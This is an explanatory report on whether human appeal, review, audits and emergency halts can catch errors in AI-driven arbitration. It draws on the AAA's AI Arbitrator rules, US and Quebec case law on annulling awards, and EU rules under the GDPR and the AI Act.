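# Human appeal and emergency halts in automated arbitration: can human review catch algorithmic failure?

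## What are automated arbitration, human appeal and a circuit-breaker halt?

Automated arbitration is private, binding dispute resolution in which software decides the case or drafts the decision. The software is now usually a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Proponents of automated arbitration rely on two backstops. One is human appeal, where a party objects to the machine's decision and a person decides the case again. The other is a halt, or circuit breaker, which is a rule or power that stops the system from issuing or carrying out decisions when a warning sign appears. How much either can help depends on the kind of mistake the software makes and on some features of arbitration that long predate computers.

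### A private decision that courts rarely reopen

In an arbitration, two parties take their dispute to a private decider instead of a court. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, which has its own arbitration rules, both sides must agree to arbitrate, often in a contract clause signed before the dispute. Neither side can then withdraw on its own, although it could withdraw from a mediation. The decision, called the award, binds them both. Ciarb, the professional body for arbitrators, lists confidentiality, awards that courts will enforce and limited grounds for appeal among arbitration's attractions.

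Courts in the United States have very limited power to review an arbitrator's decision. In a 2013 case, an arbitrator read a contract between Oxford, a health insurer, and Sutter, a doctor, as allowing class proceedings, in which one claimant acts for many. Oxford thought he had badly misread it. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously let the decision stand, whatever a court might think of its merits. In a passage that Courthouse News quoted, Justice Kagan wrote that even a grave error is not enough to overturn a decision, and that the "potential for those mistakes is the price of agreeing to arbitration."

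American courts can annul an arbitration award only on narrow, mainly procedural grounds, so a party whose only complaint is that the arbitrator got it wrong has almost no recourse. That may be reasonable with human arbitrators, since one person's misreading usually affects one case, but software can repeat the same misreading in every similar case, and courts will not correct it however often it recurs. The arbitration service therefore has to do most of the correcting itself, before an award becomes final.

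### How much the software does

In the least automated systems, software only prepares the case file. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models identify the facts, the points of disagreement and the arguments, and turn a rambling dispute into a structured summary for a human judge. Even here the line between summarising and deciding is blurry, because the models also assess which party is stronger overall and whether the judge should accept each demand. A judge who uses all of the output therefore starts with a recommended outcome.

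At the next level, the software drafts the award and a person signs it. Sinnott, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator for construction disputes works this way. Some providers treat the human step as temporary. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) describes Arbitrus, a service whose models classify the case, reason about the law and check the response. People review the outputs "at least during the initial deployment phase."

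In the most automated systems, the decision takes effect automatically, usually through escrow, where a third party holds the disputed money and releases it to the winner, who doesn't have to go to court to collect. Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, comes close to this. When traders dispute whether the event happened, holders of a digital token called UMA vote, and the vote determines the payout. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that advanced language models with controlled access to public information closely matched the final outcomes. The voters may be wrong, so matching them doesn't prove that the models were right, and the paper proposes that models complement the human process, not replace it.

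Deciding a dispute and carrying out the decision can be automated separately. Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, automated enforcement long before it automated decisions. Alipay, the payment service, holds a buyer's payment until the buyer confirms receipt. If the two sides cannot agree and mediation fails, a panel of volunteer users (since late 2014, 16 chosen at random) can vote on the case. The majority wins, there is no appeal, and Alipay pays the winner automatically. Lin (2025), in *Self-Regulatory ODR in China’s e-Commerce Market*, reports that 15.87 million disputes went through this system between 2012 and the end of 2018. eBay and PayPal automated more of the process of reaching a resolution. Colin Rule, then their director of online dispute resolution, reported in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (2010) that they had more than 60 million disputes a year and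 that software alone resolved 90% of them. Most cases ended amicably, though, so much of that was software steering people towards a settlement.

Language models are now starting to take on the work that Taobao left to people. *CyberJurors* (2026) introduces a set of 6,000 real e-commerce disputes for testing AI verdicts modeled on these crowdsourced juries. In May 2026 China Daily reported that Alibaba's AI agents would process refunds and handle customer disputes automatically. Caixin Global's *E-Commerce Giants Step Up AI Rollouts to Boost Sales* (2025) reports that Alibaba's AI customer service closed around 100 million cases without human support, though only some of these will have been disputes.

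### Forethought's "Arb-as-a-Service"

Forethought, a research organisation that works on how society might handle the arrival of advanced AI, proposes a more ambitious version. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series on tools that near-term AI could make possible, includes a cheap, fast and neutral adjudicator. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* gives the details. The aim is to enable the many deals that never happen because a dispute would cost too much to settle. An "Arb-as-a-Service" layer that plugs into contracts and marketplaces would remove that obstacle.

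Before any dispute, the service reads the contract, extracts the key terms and asks the parties to confirm its interpretation. It might also flag terms that look unenforceable or suggest clearer ones. When a dispute arises, it gathers documents, transaction logs and messages from the platforms the parties use, offers each side an interview and takes further evidence. It then models how the case looks from different viewpoints (legal precedent, commonsense morality and each party's own), simulates a debate where they disagree, and judges which outcome is fairest. It gives the parties a detailed explanation that cites precedents. The service can optionally execute the judgement automatically through escrow or ordinary payment systems, with graduated penalties for a party who doesn't comply and a small extra sanction for evidence it finds very likely to be fraudulent.

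A party who is unhappy with the result can appeal in stages. For a small fee, they can submit more evidence and have an automated system reconsider the case in more depth. For larger fees, they can bring in human auditors, and as a last resort they can go to court. Forethought expects the later stages to be used rarely: "Human appeal exists but is rarely needed; sampling audits keep the system honest."

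That sentence is the claim to test. Its first half could mean either that few parties will appeal or that few decisions will be wrong. Forethought presumably means the second, but an operator can directly observe only the first, and a service can have few appeals and many errors if the losing parties don't notice the errors or don't think an appeal is worth the fee. The lowest level of appeal, automated reconsideration, may well repeat the original mistake if it runs on the same model as the original decision. The sketch also doesn't include a halt. Audits are supposed to keep the system reliable, but Forethought doesn't say what happens right after an audit finds a problem.

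Forethought says that systems may not yet have good enough judgement for high-stakes cases, that they lack a way to handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events, and that nobody can currently verify fairness and neutrality to the standard the full version would need. Parties would also have to trust the service, and either the legal system would have to recognise its awards or the contract would have to enforce itself. Forethought is unsure about legal recognition. Broyde and Mei (2024) are more confident, arguing in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration* that the Federal Arbitration Act, the main US arbitration statute, already lets parties choose an AI arbitrator by contract. As first steps, Forethought suggests low-stakes or purely digital disputes, and a pilot in which the machine and human arbitrators decide the same real cases in parallel but only the human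 decisions count.

Better models should reduce the judgement problem, but they may not reduce the evidence problem, because they also help people forge evidence.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 people who deal with refund disputes for merchants and platforms. Chinese platforms approve many refunds automatically when the price is low enough and the buyer's message contains certain keywords, often without asking for the goods back. Buyers have learned to send AI-generated photographs of mould on fresh food or cracks in a screen. Disputes that the automated stage can't settle go to human reviewers, but they look at the same photographs, and platforms and merchants prefer a quick resolution to a strict check. The interviews can't show how common the fraud is, but they do show that human reviewers don't always have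 better evidence than the automated system.

### Isolated errors and systematic failures

An isolated error is a mistake in one case, while a systematic failure is a single fault that causes wrong decisions in many similar cases.

Suppose a service decides 2,000 disputes a week and gets 3% of them, or 60, wrong. "Wrong" means that a competent arbitrator with the same file and enough time would have decided the other way. The 60 errors are unrelated; for example, the model misreads a date in one case and overlooks an attachment in another. Then the provider updates the model, and the new version gets 40% of claims about late delivery wrong. These claims make up a tenth of all cases, so that is 80 wrong decisions out of 200. The error rate on the other 1,800 cases stays at 3%, which adds 54 wrong decisions and brings the weekly total to about 134.

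The service still gets more than 93% of its decisions right overall, and no single file contains any sign of a change. But 80 of the 134 errors now have the same cause, and correcting them by hand will not prevent another 80 next week.

It won't always be clear whether an error is isolated or systematic. A model that gives slightly too much weight to longer submissions would make errors that look unrelated but share a cause. A systematic failure can also start without an update. If the system accepts a forged photograph once, it will probably accept it again, and other people will learn that the method works.

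### Four safeguards

Review before release means that a person checks each machine decision before it takes effect, which is what people usually mean by a human in the loop. In principle it can catch both kinds of mistake, because reviewers see all 134 wrong decisions. But they see them one at a time, among 1,866 good ones. Ten reviewers might each correct eight late-delivery decisions without realising that the model has a fault, unless somebody collects the corrections and looks for a pattern. Review before release also cancels much of the saving from automation, because at half an hour a file, 2,000 files a week take 1,000 hours, or about 25 full-time staff.

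Human appeal costs less because a person reviews only the cases where a party objects. (Forethought calls the people on its ladder "auditors", but they would be hearing appeals.) It works well for isolated errors, since the losing party often knows exactly which date the machine misread, and a fresh decision can correct the mistake. It works less well for systematic failures, because parties who appeal may get the right result, but those who don't are left with the wrong one, and the fault stays in the model. A run of successful appeals over late delivery could serve as a warning, but only if someone keeps track of them.

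In a blind audit, people decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the machine's answer, and the operator compares the two sets of decisions. Hiding the answer guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Forethought's sampling audits could work like this, though the sketch leaves open whether the auditors would see the machine's answer first. An audit does little for the victim of an isolated error, since that case will probably not be in the sample. But it lets the operator estimate how often the machine is wrong, including in cases where nobody complained. That estimate can expose a systematic failure, though the audit itself doesn't stop it.

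Once somebody has spotted the late-delivery fault, a halt prevents all 80 of next week's wrong decisions. It can cover only late-delivery claims while the other 1,800 cases a week continue. It also needs a restart condition, meaning what the operator must show before the halted system may run again. A halt doesn't correct awards already issued, and nobody would shut down a service over one misread date. If the fault ran for five weeks before the halt, the system will have issued about 400 wrong late-delivery awards. Escrow may have paid on many of them, and an American court will not reopen them just because they are wrong.

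## What human checks does AI arbitration have today?

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit that administers private disputes across the United States, runs an arbitration service called the AI Arbitrator. The service opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). (The ICDR is the AAA's international division.) A human arbitrator reviews and signs the award before it is released. The service's published rules don't provide for a human appeal of the kind on Forethought's ladder. After the award is signed, a party who thinks it is wrong can ask for clerical errors to be corrected or go to court, but courts correct very little.

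### From filing to signature

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties have to opt in. The claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. A respondent who brings a counterclaim pays another $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to accept. If the respondent declines, the AAA refunds the claimant and, if the parties had already agreed to AAA arbitration, handles the case in the traditional way.

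There is no hearing. The claimant has ten business days to submit its arguments and evidence, the respondent has ten to answer, and the claimant has another ten to reply. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties can comment on its summaries. The AAA calls the parties the "first level of human oversight", and they are good at checking the summaries. For example, a contractor who knows the project will quickly notice if the software has matched an invoice to the wrong delivery.

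The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) national roster, and the AAA replaces the arbitrator if a party objects because of bias or a similar reason. The arbitrator starts work before there is a draft award. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the arbitrator reads the case summaries alongside the parties' comments and confirms the structure the AI will use for its legal analysis. *AI Arbitrator*, the AAA's main page for the service, adds that the arbitrator can edit the AI's summaries of the key issues and give feedback on its analysis of them. This early involvement should help the arbitrator catch omissions, because it is easier to add a missing issue to an outline than to notice its absence from a finished award that reads well.

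The AI then drafts an award, which may cover damages, attorney's fees and costs, and gives brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, though the AAA can extend this in exceptional circumstances. After the award, the parties have ten business days to ask the arbitrator to fix clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision itself.

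The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. They can correct the AI's summary of their arguments, but they can't respond to its reasons for deciding against them. If the AI summarizes a contract clause accurately but misapplies it in the draft, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award becomes binding. The parties can agree at the start that the award will be advisory, so neither has to accept it.

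The rules also let the AAA or the arbitrator step in to direct the AI, let the AAA take an unsuitable case off the platform, and let the parties agree to pause their case for up to 30 days. Each of these powers applies to a single case. The rules set no condition under which the AAA must halt the whole service, and they don't require it to tell earlier parties if it later discovers a fault that may have affected their awards. As the operator, the AAA could presumably switch the service off whenever it wanted, but the parties can't know what would lead it to do so.

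A Canadian service gives the human arbitrator a smaller role, according to its operator. ADR Chambers (2026) launched aiADR in August for disputes over small sums. The software identifies the issues, makes findings of fact and law, and reaches a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the award to confirm that the reasoning is sound. This is a weaker test than checking that the result is correct, because an award can follow logically from a fact that the software got wrong. An arbitrator will find such a mistake only by going back to the evidence.

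### Training, claimed savings and missing figures

The AAA trained its system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards and refined it with help from arbitrators and construction lawyers. One of them, Pipkin, recalls in *From Skeptic to Steward* that the group spent 2025 testing the outputs and the logic of each step, and that the developers acted on its feedback each week. The experience turned his scepticism into trust, but he doesn't give an error rate.

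Past awards are an obvious source of training data, but they may contain errors, few of which have probably been found because courts almost never review the merits. If many construction arbitrators share a questionable habit, such as being too strict about notice periods, the model could learn it. A reviewer from the same roster might share the habit and see nothing wrong with the model's draft.

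On its main page, the AAA advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster. The National Law Review attributes these figures to early testing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not issued its first award as of March 2026, so the figures circulating that spring can hardly have come from many real cases.

*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) also reports a more generous AAA estimate, a reduction from 60–75 days to 30–45 days. Comparing the shortest times and the longest times separately gives a cut of 40–50%, about twice the advertised saving. The AAA may be counting from a different starting point, because its own timetable makes 45 days difficult. The response and the three main submissions can take ten business days each, or eight weeks in total, before the parties have commented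 on the case summary. Even with fast software, a very fast case therefore requires the parties to file early.

By December 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) had opened the service to commercial as well as construction disputes, but still only for two-party, documents-only cases. It considers the tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex factual issues, according to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026). Volumes are probably still low. In the AAA's podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, its chief operating officer, Frank Rossi, said there are hundreds of documents-only construction cases each year. Only some of those will have two parties who both want to use AI. Rossi also said he wasn't sure anybody wanted to be the first user.

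The AAA's main page doesn't show how many cases the service has decided, how often arbitrators change the drafts, or how long they spend on them. The law firm Travers Smith has said it would be interesting for parties to know whether human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. The AAA could work this out by comparing each draft with the signed award.

The share of drafts that arbitrators change would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show how many errors they miss. Suppose they change the outcome in 5 drafts out of 100, and all 5 changes are right. The published rate would be 5% whether they caught every error or there were 15 wrong drafts and they missed 10. Review times would help a little, since nobody can check a 300-page file in ten minutes. A blind audit would show how many drafts were wrong.

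### Saving the arbitrator's time

A full check takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use the service. How serious this is depends on which part of the arbitrator's work the AI replaces.

Suppose an arbitrator normally spends 20 hours on a documents-only case: 8 reading the file, 4 deciding who should win and 8 writing the award. If the AI writes a draft good enough to edit in an hour, the arbitrator saves 7 hours, or 35%, and still reads every page. To save 45%, or 9 hours, the arbitrator would have to take the other 2 from reading or deciding. This is only an illustration, because the AAA's percentages refer to cost, not arbitrators' hours. But it suggests that a moderate saving is compatible with careful review, and that the risk to that review grows as the operator seeks larger savings.

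The flat fee could have the same effect. The rules don't specify how much of the $2,500 goes to the arbitrator, but even the full amount would cover only a little over six hours for someone who charges $400 an hour, less than the reading time in the example. An arbitrator with a long file has to work for less than their normal rate or rely more on the summaries. A shorter file would ease the problem, and the AAA has simple cases in mind.

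An arbitrator who relies on the summaries can still find a contradiction, a strange result or a gap in the reasoning by reading the draft. But to discover that the AI overlooked an amendment to the contract, they have to read the amendment. The parties' comments may alert them to it, but the parties never see the draft, so they don't know which documents will matter to it.

In the podcast, Rossi said that the AAA wants to "reduce the human touch points, as much as possible" because that makes the process efficient. He was talking about the whole service, including support staff, and he wanted people to remain available as a safety net. He wasn't proposing that arbitrators read less carefully. Still, an organisation that judges its success by speed also needs a way to detect when arbitrators are working too quickly.

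The AAA's general guidance of March 2025 requires arbitrators to cross-check AI output against primary sources and to keep complete control of the decision, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). But Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* (March 2026) reports that the AAA had not yet published firm guidance for the AI Arbitrator on how deeply the human arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft.

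One supporter of the project, writing in the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* in May 2026, addresses the worry that arbitrators will rubber-stamp the drafts. The writer prefers to believe that they will be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an important experiment. That seems plausible for the first few dozen cases, but less so for the five-hundredth, when the experiment has become routine and the previous 50 drafts have all looked fine.

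### What a court can correct

Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act allows a court to annul an award on four grounds: the award was obtained by corruption, fraud or undue means; the arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt; the arbitrator committed misconduct, such as refusing to hear material evidence; or the arbitrator exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that there is no final and definite award. Section 11 allows a court to correct an obvious miscalculation or misdescription, a decision on something the parties never submitted, or a defect of form. A party generally has three months to seek either remedy.

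Suppose a subcontractor claims $90,000 for extra work under a contract that requires written notice, and gave that notice by email. The AI drafts an award rejecting the claim because it overlooks a definition elsewhere in the contract that counts email as written notice. The arbitrator misses the error and signs. Nobody has committed fraud or refused to hear evidence, and after *Oxford Health v. Sutter* a misread contract is not enough to annul the award. If the award had instead accepted the claim but mistakenly added up the invoices to $80,000, the arbitrator or a court could correct the total on request.

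Some other faults that AI might introduce fit the grounds poorly. An arbitrator who relies on a summary that leaves out an exhibit has not clearly refused to hear it. Forged evidence could fall under fraud, but courts generally want to know why the losing party didn't discover the forgery before the award. Cases about partiality usually concern an arbitrator's interests and relationships, so it's unclear how a court would treat software that slightly favours whichever side writes more. A party would also need many awards to demonstrate this bias, and they are hard to obtain because arbitration is confidential.

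Parties cannot write a broader right of court review into their contract under the Federal Arbitration Act's streamlined procedure. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and Mattel had agreed that a court should annul the award if the arbitrator's legal conclusions were wrong. The Supreme Court refused to enforce that clause, holding that sections 10 and 11 of the Act contain the only grounds for annulling or changing an award under that procedure. The Court left open whether state law could allow more, and California's Supreme Court accepted a clause of this kind later the same year. Parties who want a judge to check an AI-assisted award for legal errors therefore have to choose a state that allows it.

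If the winner needs to collect in another country, the New York Convention of 1958 usually applies. More than 170 countries have joined it, and their courts must enforce foreign awards, with a short list of exceptions. A court can refuse if, for example, a party had no chance to present its case, the arbitrator went beyond the dispute, the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed, or enforcement would violate the country's public policy. A mistake about the facts or the law is not one of the exceptions. Refusal also helps only if the loser still has the money, and an escrow service may already have paid it out.

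Both systems assume a human arbitrator whose conduct a court can examine. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that it's questionable whether the federal statute would support a purely AI award without human sign-off. A signature therefore has legal value for the operator as well as practical value for the parties. It keeps its legal value even if the arbitrator hardly looked at the draft, unless somebody can prove that the review was inadequate.

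### Appeal to a second panel

Parties who want the merits reviewed can agree to an appeal within arbitration. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA Commercial Arbitration Rules, Forms & Fee Schedule* lists Optional Appellate Arbitration Rules. Under the version the AAA introduced in 2013, a losing party has 30 days to appeal to a new panel, normally of three arbitrators. The panel looks for legal errors that are material and prejudicial and for findings of fact that are clearly wrong. It can adopt the original award or replace it with its own, but it can't order a new hearing. Courts then treat the result like any other award.

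This would probably help the subcontractor in the example above. The panel would read the contract, find the definition and replace the award. But both parties have to agree to the appellate rules, and they are much more likely to do so before the dispute than after one of them has won. Three arbitrators also cost more than one. If each spent 5 hours on the case at $400 an hour, their time would cost $6,000, compared with $2,500 for the whole original arbitration. That might be worth paying in a dispute over $90,000, but not in one over $5,000.

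The AI Led Arbitration Rules don't mention an appeal, and it's unclear whether the AAA would let parties combine the two sets of rules. If it did, the appeal would make up for some hasty review by the first arbitrator, but only for parties who knew to ask for it in advance and whose disputes were large enough to justify it.

### An award that rested on invented law

A Canadian case shows that a court can annul an award when the arbitrator relies too heavily on AI and leaves evidence of it. On 22 April 2026, Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled a sole arbitrator's award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the arbitrator had dismissed a clinic's claim for millions from a public health institution. The clinic then showed that many of the court decisions and legal sources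 in the award did not exist.

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes every legal citation in the award as an AI invention. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* describes the authorities as invented or irrelevant. On either account, the award had no real legal support.

The judge objected to how the arbitrator had reached the decision. The parties had chosen a person to decide their dispute, but by basing his reasoning on sources that AI had made up, the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power", according to the judgment quoted in *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026). *Superior Court of Québec* (Schafler, Howie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court considered this a serious breach of the procedure the parties had agreed to. An ordinary error of law would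 not have been enough to annul the award, since Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure, like the American statute, doesn't let a court reconsider the merits. The use of AI was not in itself a ground for annulment either, as *Québec* (Arbitration Matters) explains.

In a hypothetical second award in the same dispute, the arbitrator delegates just as much and gives the draft just as little thought, but the AI cites real cases and misunderstands them. The clinic loses the same millions for equally bad reasons. Its lawyers check the citations and find that every case exists. They can argue that the cases don't support the result, but the court can't consider errors of law. They may suspect that the arbitrator barely read the draft, but they have no evidence to show a judge.

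Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* quotes Judge Sheehan's warning that invented citations can look exactly like genuine ones until someone examines them carefully. That examination can establish whether a cited case exists, but there is no similar test for whether an arbitrator exercised independent judgement. As models improve and invent fewer sources, arbitrators' overreliance on them will become harder to detect, while subtler errors may remain.

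Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, published in June 2026, raises the same problem of how to detect excessive reliance on AI when there is no obvious hallucination. Bolado (2026) reports in *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* that the International Chamber of Commerce, which administers many international arbitrations, is about to issue a framework meant to ensure that arbitrators make the decisions themselves. Conscientious arbitrators can use such a framework to learn where the limit is, but it won't help the clinic in the second example unless arbitrators must also keep some record of what they checked.

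It is also uncertain whether an American court would follow Quebec. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to annul an award under the federal statute. The case for annulment is stronger when an award rests entirely on invented authorities, but the challenger would still have to show that the arbitrator had exceeded their powers or committed misconduct.

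### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American court was asked to consider an arbitrator's alleged delegation to AI but never reached the question. In April 2025, John LaPaglia, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the Steam video game store, asked a federal court in California to annul the award. He alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI and had combined his claim with other people's without consent.

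SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* sets out the evidence. The arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. He had mentioned that he wanted to finish before a trip and that he had used ChatGPT for writing in the past. The award allegedly contained facts that were not in the record, some of them about the gaming company Roblox. LaPaglia's side also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written the award, and it answered that AI probably had.

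The ChatGPT answer is weak evidence because language models do not reliably recognise AI writing, which is one reason The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) calls the claim "iffy". The facts from outside the record are more troubling, but a hurried human who knows something about video games could also have added them. All of this is much weaker than the proof in the Quebec case, where anyone could search for the citations and find that they did not exist.

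On 9 December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. According to LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026), the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself entitle a party to go to federal court. LaPaglia needed another basis for jurisdiction, and the amount at stake did not reach the $75,000 required for cases based on the parties being from different states. The dismissal is the latest development listed in Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025). The court did not decide the AI allegations, so a state court could in principle still consider them, although the short deadlines for challenging an award would be an obstacle. Many users of low-cost AI arbitration will face the same jurisdictional problem because their disputes will involve less than $75,000.

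Losing parties may also find it harder than LaPaglia did to argue that the arbitrator handed the decision to a machine, because under the AI Led Arbitration Rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. A losing party could still argue that it consented only on condition that a human arbitrator would review that decision, and that no real review took place. To prove this, the party would want to compare the AI's draft with the signed award and ask the arbitrator how long the review took. But the parties never see the draft, the AAA decides which case documents are too confidential to release, and the parties have agreed not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee as a witness.

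## When does the law require a human reviewer or a way to stop the system?

The strictest rules are European. In the European Union, a person who loses a case decided entirely by an automated system can usually demand human review, but a company can't. From 2 December 2027, providers of AI for arbitration in the EU will also have to build in a way to stop the system. Britain gives individuals a similar right to human review. The American and Canadian rules bind government bodies, so they don't apply to a private service like the AAA's.

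### The right to a human under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights.

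An arbitration award has legal effects, so a service that issues awards to consumers with no human involved would need one of the exceptions. Consent has to be explicit and freely given, and a clause deep in a marketplace's terms of use probably isn't enough. The contract exception is also doubtful, because full automation is arguably not "necessary" when a human could decide the dispute.

The service can use its own staff rather than independent reviewers, but the review generally has to be free. Article 12 of the GDPR bars charges for actions under Article 22 unless a request is clearly unfounded or excessive. Forethought's ladder, where a party pays a larger fee to bring in human auditors, would have to change for European consumers whose cases a machine had decided alone.

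Article 22 protects only individuals. If a consumer and a limited company argue over a €200 phone, only the consumer can demand human review after losing. Even if the system made as many mistakes against companies as against consumers, a service that offered only the legal minimum would correct some of the mistakes against consumers and none of those against companies. Article 22 would not help construction companies like those that use the AAA's service, even if they were European.

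### When someone else signs

The CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA judgment makes it harder for an operator to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign each award. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a negative report on her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

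The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was insufficient. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. It reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would escape Article 22 because it only prepared the decision, and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

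A draft award could play the same role as the score. If arbitrators adopt nearly every draft, a court might treat the draft as the real decision and find that the arbitrator's signature doesn't take the service outside Article 22. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. But the CJEU tied its reasoning to the involvement of three separate participants, the agency, the bank and the customer. An arbitrator also receives a reasoned draft and the whole file, while a bank receives little more than a number.

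A high adoption rate for the machine's drafts wouldn't prove that arbitrators had handed it the decision, because a diligent arbitrator will sign most drafts if most are right. A court would need to know what each arbitrator did.

### When human involvement counts as real

In April 2023, in a case brought by Uber drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of their dismissals was little more than symbolic. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. But it hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person. In a companion case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to tell drivers more about how its systems scored and penalised them.

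In the Uber case, the company had to show that its human review was real, which fits the GDPR's general principle that an organisation must be able to demonstrate its compliance. In an annulment case, by contrast, the losing party bears the burden of proof. A European operator would therefore be wise to record who reviewed each draft, which documents they opened, how long they took and what they changed.

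In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection regulators said they expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, rather than make a token gesture. The AAA's arbitrators would probably meet the requirements for authority and competence, but it would be harder to show that they read the whole file. ADR Chambers' Canadian service might struggle to meet the guidelines if it operated in Europe, because its arbitrators mainly check the reasoning.

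A reviewer can fully meet this standard and still miss an error. The regulators assume in their guidelines that qualified people with real authority will notice mistakes. The researcher Ben Green found the same assumption in many oversight policies.

### A pending change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seemed to agree with EDRi at first. An early Council text had apparently dropped the change to the article's structure, a move that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed.

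The Council of the EU's draft of June 2026, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, retains one practical change, which would let an automated decision count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would remove the main obstacle to using the contract exception for automated consumer arbitration. The draft also keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so a consumer who lost could still ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

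The Council of the EU announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree.

### The AI Act and its stop button

Annex III of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk. Point 8 covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, and systems used in a similar way in "alternative dispute resolution", which means settling disputes outside court. As *Clashing Frameworks* explains, the Act doesn't distinguish between types of alternative dispute resolution, but the high-risk label depends on whether the process has legal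 effects for the parties, as arbitration does and other methods often don't.

An AI that drafts awards would therefore be high-risk if people used its output in the EU, even in a dispute between two companies. A tool that only sorts exhibits by date probably wouldn't be, because the Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks that don't materially influence the outcome. A tool that summarizes cases is harder to classify. Summarizing is preparatory, but an arbitrator who relies on the summary may never learn about a document it leaves out.

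The Act is harder to apply when an arbitrator asks a general chatbot to draft an award. Most duties under the Act depend on what the provider intended the system for, and companies don't usually sell general chatbots for deciding disputes. But someone who changes a general system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. On a strict reading, a sole arbitrator could then have to produce the same technical documentation as a software company, though a regulator seems very unlikely to insist on that.

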